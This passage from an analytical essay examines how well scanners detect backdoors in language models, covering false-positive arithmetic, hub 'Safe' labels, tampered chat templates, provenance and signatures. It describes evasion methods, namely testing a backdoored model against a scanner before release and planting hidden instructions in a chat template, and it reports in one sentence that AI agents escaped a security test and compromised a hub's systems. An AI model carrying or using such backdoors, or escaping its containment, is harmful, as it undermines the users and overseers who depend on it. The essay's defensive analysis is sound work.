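| Share of backdoored models outside the threat model | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | Share of missed backdoors that the scanner could never have detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.21% | 48% |
| 25% | 0.34% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56% | 89% |
| 90% | 0.91% | 99% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 100% |

If q is 50%, even a scanner that never missed a backdoor within its threat model would only lower the chance of a backdoor to 0.50%, compared with 0.56% for the actual scanner. Most of the remaining risk comes from attacks the scanner wasn't built for.

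We can't estimate q from published tests, because researchers choose which attacks to include. There is reason to doubt that q is small. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that fine-tuning planted the backdoor and that a fixed phrase activates it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) raises the possibility that backdoors planted in pretraining use the model's normal machinery. If they do, detectors that look for unusual internal activity would miss them.

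### What an alarm means

The detector that Zeng and colleagues developed for edited neurons flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, of which 100 had such a backdoor, it would flag about 91 of the 100 and about 960 of the other 9,900, so only about 9% of the flagged models would be backdoored. The false positive rate was measured on only 31 clean models, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. If only one model in 10,000 had such a backdoor, about one in 1,000 flagged models would be backdoored.

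A scanner that raises no false alarms on a few clean models may still have the same problem. If it wrongly flags a share f of clean models, it will flag none of 13 with probability (1 − f)¹³, which stays above 5% until f reaches 20.6%. Bullwinkel and colleagues' result of no false alarms on 13 clean models is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate of up to about 21%. If the rate were that high and one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 4% of alarms would be correct. On Hugging Face, which had over 2.1 million models when Digregorio and colleagues examined it, the scanner would wrongly flag more than 400,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would have required about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

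An alarm is more useful if someone can check it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returns candidate triggers, which the owner can test on the model. A second detector can also help. If it had the same error rates as Zeng and colleagues' detector, and the two made their errors independently, a model that both flagged would have a 47% chance of being backdoored. But their errors may well not be independent, since both detectors could react to the same harmless oddity in a model.

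### Attackers have the scanner too

An attacker who can run a scanner, or upload a model to a hub and read the verdict, can check a backdoored model in advance and release only one that passes. The scanner's detection rate against this attacker is zero, however well it did in published tests.

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin argued that no complete defence is possible against attackers who set weights by hand, because they can adapt the weights to any defence they know about. They supported this by analogy with ordinary software, where no program can reliably find and remove malicious code, but didn't prove it. In tests on four image datasets, their backdoors worked on at least 96% of images containing the trigger and reduced accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points. Screening the training data has a similar weakness. Balcells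 Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Which file did the scanner examine?

A scan result applies only to the exact file scanned. Owners often change a model afterwards by fine-tuning it, attaching an adapter, merging it with another model or quantising it (storing its weights less precisely to save memory). A poisoned training set or a malicious adapter can add a backdoor to a model that was clean when scanned.

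A clean scan of the developer's release is only indirect evidence about the quantised copies that many users run instead. Developers typically release full-precision weights, and members of the public make most of the quantised versions that people use (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). About nine in ten quantised releases on Hugging Face use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and other components into a single file.

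One of those other components is the chat template, a small program that runs every time someone uses the model and arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. Fogel and colleagues showed that a tampered template can add hidden instructions when a certain phrase appears in the user's message. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and did not measurably change otherwise. The weights stay the same, so comparing them with a trusted copy would not reveal the tampering. The tampered files also passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans.

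This gap should be easier to close than most, because a template is readable text that a hub could compare with the developer's version. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates among about 180,000 GGUF repositories. A backdoor that a supplier has split between the model and the chip is much harder to check for.

### What does a hub's "Safe" label cover?

Digregorio and colleagues compared five popular model hubs and found that only Hugging Face documented active security scanning. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file for malware whenever someone changes the repository. It also checks for leaked passwords and keys, and for suspicious contents in pickle files, which can run code when loaded. Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, provide further scanners.

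JFrog's scanner looks for malicious code inside model files. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a search for code that runs while a model loads, and warns that "not all malicious models are marked Dangerous". Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says the product "detects malicious behavior in machine learning models", which could easily be mistaken for a description of a backdoor test.

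The scan behind the "Safe" label effectively has a detection rate of zero for backdoors in the weights, so if the chance of such a backdoor was 1% before the scan, it is still 1% afterward.

The label can also be wrong about malicious code. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited flaws they had found in two model formats, including Skops, which Hugging Face had introduced as a secure format. None of the hub's scanners supported Skops. One scanner returned "No issue", another returned "not a model", and the hub labelled both malicious Skops files "Safe". The hub also marked some harmless models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can carry code.

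Labels matter because they change what people do. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had shared or loaded models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with scanners. Turning on a loading option called "safe mode" cut the number who worried about malicious code from 44 to 8. The sample was small and not representative. The researchers had found several ways around safe mode, and Google's security team told them it was not reliable enough to count as a security boundary. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) says that trust in a hub's reputation may likewise lead users to overlook warnings or turn off protections.

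A company that relaxes other precautions after a clean scan can end up with a higher expected loss than it had before the scan. Suppose it restricts an agent so that a backdoor could do at most $100,000 of damage. If the chance of a backdoor that does this damage is 1%, the expected loss is $1,000. A clean scan lowers the chance to 0.56% if half of backdoored models are outside the threat model. If the company then gives the agent access to systems where a backdoor could do $300,000 of damage, the expected loss rises to about $1,700.

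### Why scan at all?

If half of backdoored models are of a kind the scanner can detect, it will still catch about 44 of every 100 backdoored models. This is more useful to a hub than to a single buyer, because removing one model protects everyone who would have downloaded it. The scanner will mostly catch careless attackers who reuse a published method and don't check the result.

More careful attackers may have to accept a weaker backdoor, as they did to evade DFBScanner. But Khilar's tests showed that evasion doesn't always require a weaker backdoor.

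Microsoft presents its scanner as one layer of defence among several, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* recommends combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, run-time filtering and continuous monitoring. These layers help most when they rely on different assumptions. Two scanners that look for memorised training examples will tend to miss the same backdoors, while a scanner and a limit on network access are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

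### Evidence that doesn't depend on finding the backdoor

Before any scan, the probability that a model has a backdoor depends on its provenance, the record of where it came from and who has changed it. If one in 1,000 models from an established developer has a backdoor, compared with one in 100 from strangers, choosing the developer's model cuts the risk tenfold, even for backdoors that no scanner can detect. Download counts are a poor substitute for provenance, and Zeng and colleagues warn users that popularity is not evidence of safety.

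A digital signature makes part of this record hard to forge. The developer signs a short fingerprint of the model file with a secret key, and anyone can check that the file hasn't changed since. This protects against tampering at the hub, which is a realistic concern. Zeng and colleagues recount that OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal security test in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

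A signature is no evidence about what happened to a model before it was signed. A dishonest developer can sign a backdoored model, and so can an honest one who trained on poisoned web pages or employed a dishonest insider. Quantising a model changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. The user must then either trust whoever quantised the model or quantise the signed original themselves. The signature should cover the whole package, including the chat template. Fogel and colleagues point out that ordinary software has standards for tracing a program from its source to the user, but that nothing equivalent protects templates in open-weight models.

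A trusted original also makes detection easier. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of Zeng's co-authors, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the unmodified weights. Microsoft's security team advises making this comparison before deployment and after every update.

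Hong and colleagues propose that companies that train models for others should attach a proof that they trained the model as agreed. Their example is a zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a customer can check without repeating the computation or seeing its private inputs. Such a proof could rule out weights edited by hand after training, but not poisoned training data or a backdoor hidden in the random numbers used in training, like Goldwasser and colleagues'. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

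Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage a backdoor can do, whether or not anyone can detect it. Zeng and colleagues' backdoor makes an agent run a program of the attacker's choosing, so the damage depends on what the agent can access. An agent with no access to passwords can't leak them, and one that can contact only approved addresses can't send files to an attacker's server. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft also recommends running the agent's code in an isolated environment and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Zeng and colleagues recommend logging commands, file changes and network calls, which may at least reveal a backdoor after it activates.

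Permissions don't help when the harm is in the model's answer. A model that gives a false answer, or writes insecure code that a person then installs, has not exceeded its permissions. Filters on incoming text can also miss hidden instructions. Fogel and colleagues tested such filters on two collections of agent tasks, and their tampered templates got past every one, because the templates added the instructions outside the text that the filters examined.

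### Wording for a scan report

Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs display a model's provenance and audit status before anyone downloads it, and warn that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. A general warning is easy to ignore, so a scan report should also state the conditions of the particular scan. It should not give a probability that the model is clean, because that depends on the supplier, about whom the reader may know more than the firm that ran the scan. A report on a clean result from Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner might read:

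> On 1 December 2026, Example Ltd scanned the model file whose digital fingerprint appears below and did not find a backdoor. The scanner looks for fixed trigger phrases that fine-tuning has linked to a fixed response or to insecure code. In its developers' tests, it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response and 5 of 6 with insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 21%. Its detection rate is unknown for backdoors planted in pretraining or by editing weights, for triggers that depend on the meaning or length of a prompt, and for attackers who test their models against this scanner. The scan did not cover the chat template, any adapters, or the software and hardware that run the model. The result no longer applies if anyone fine-tunes, merges or quantises the model or adds an adapter. It is not a reason to give the model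 more access or to drop other checks.
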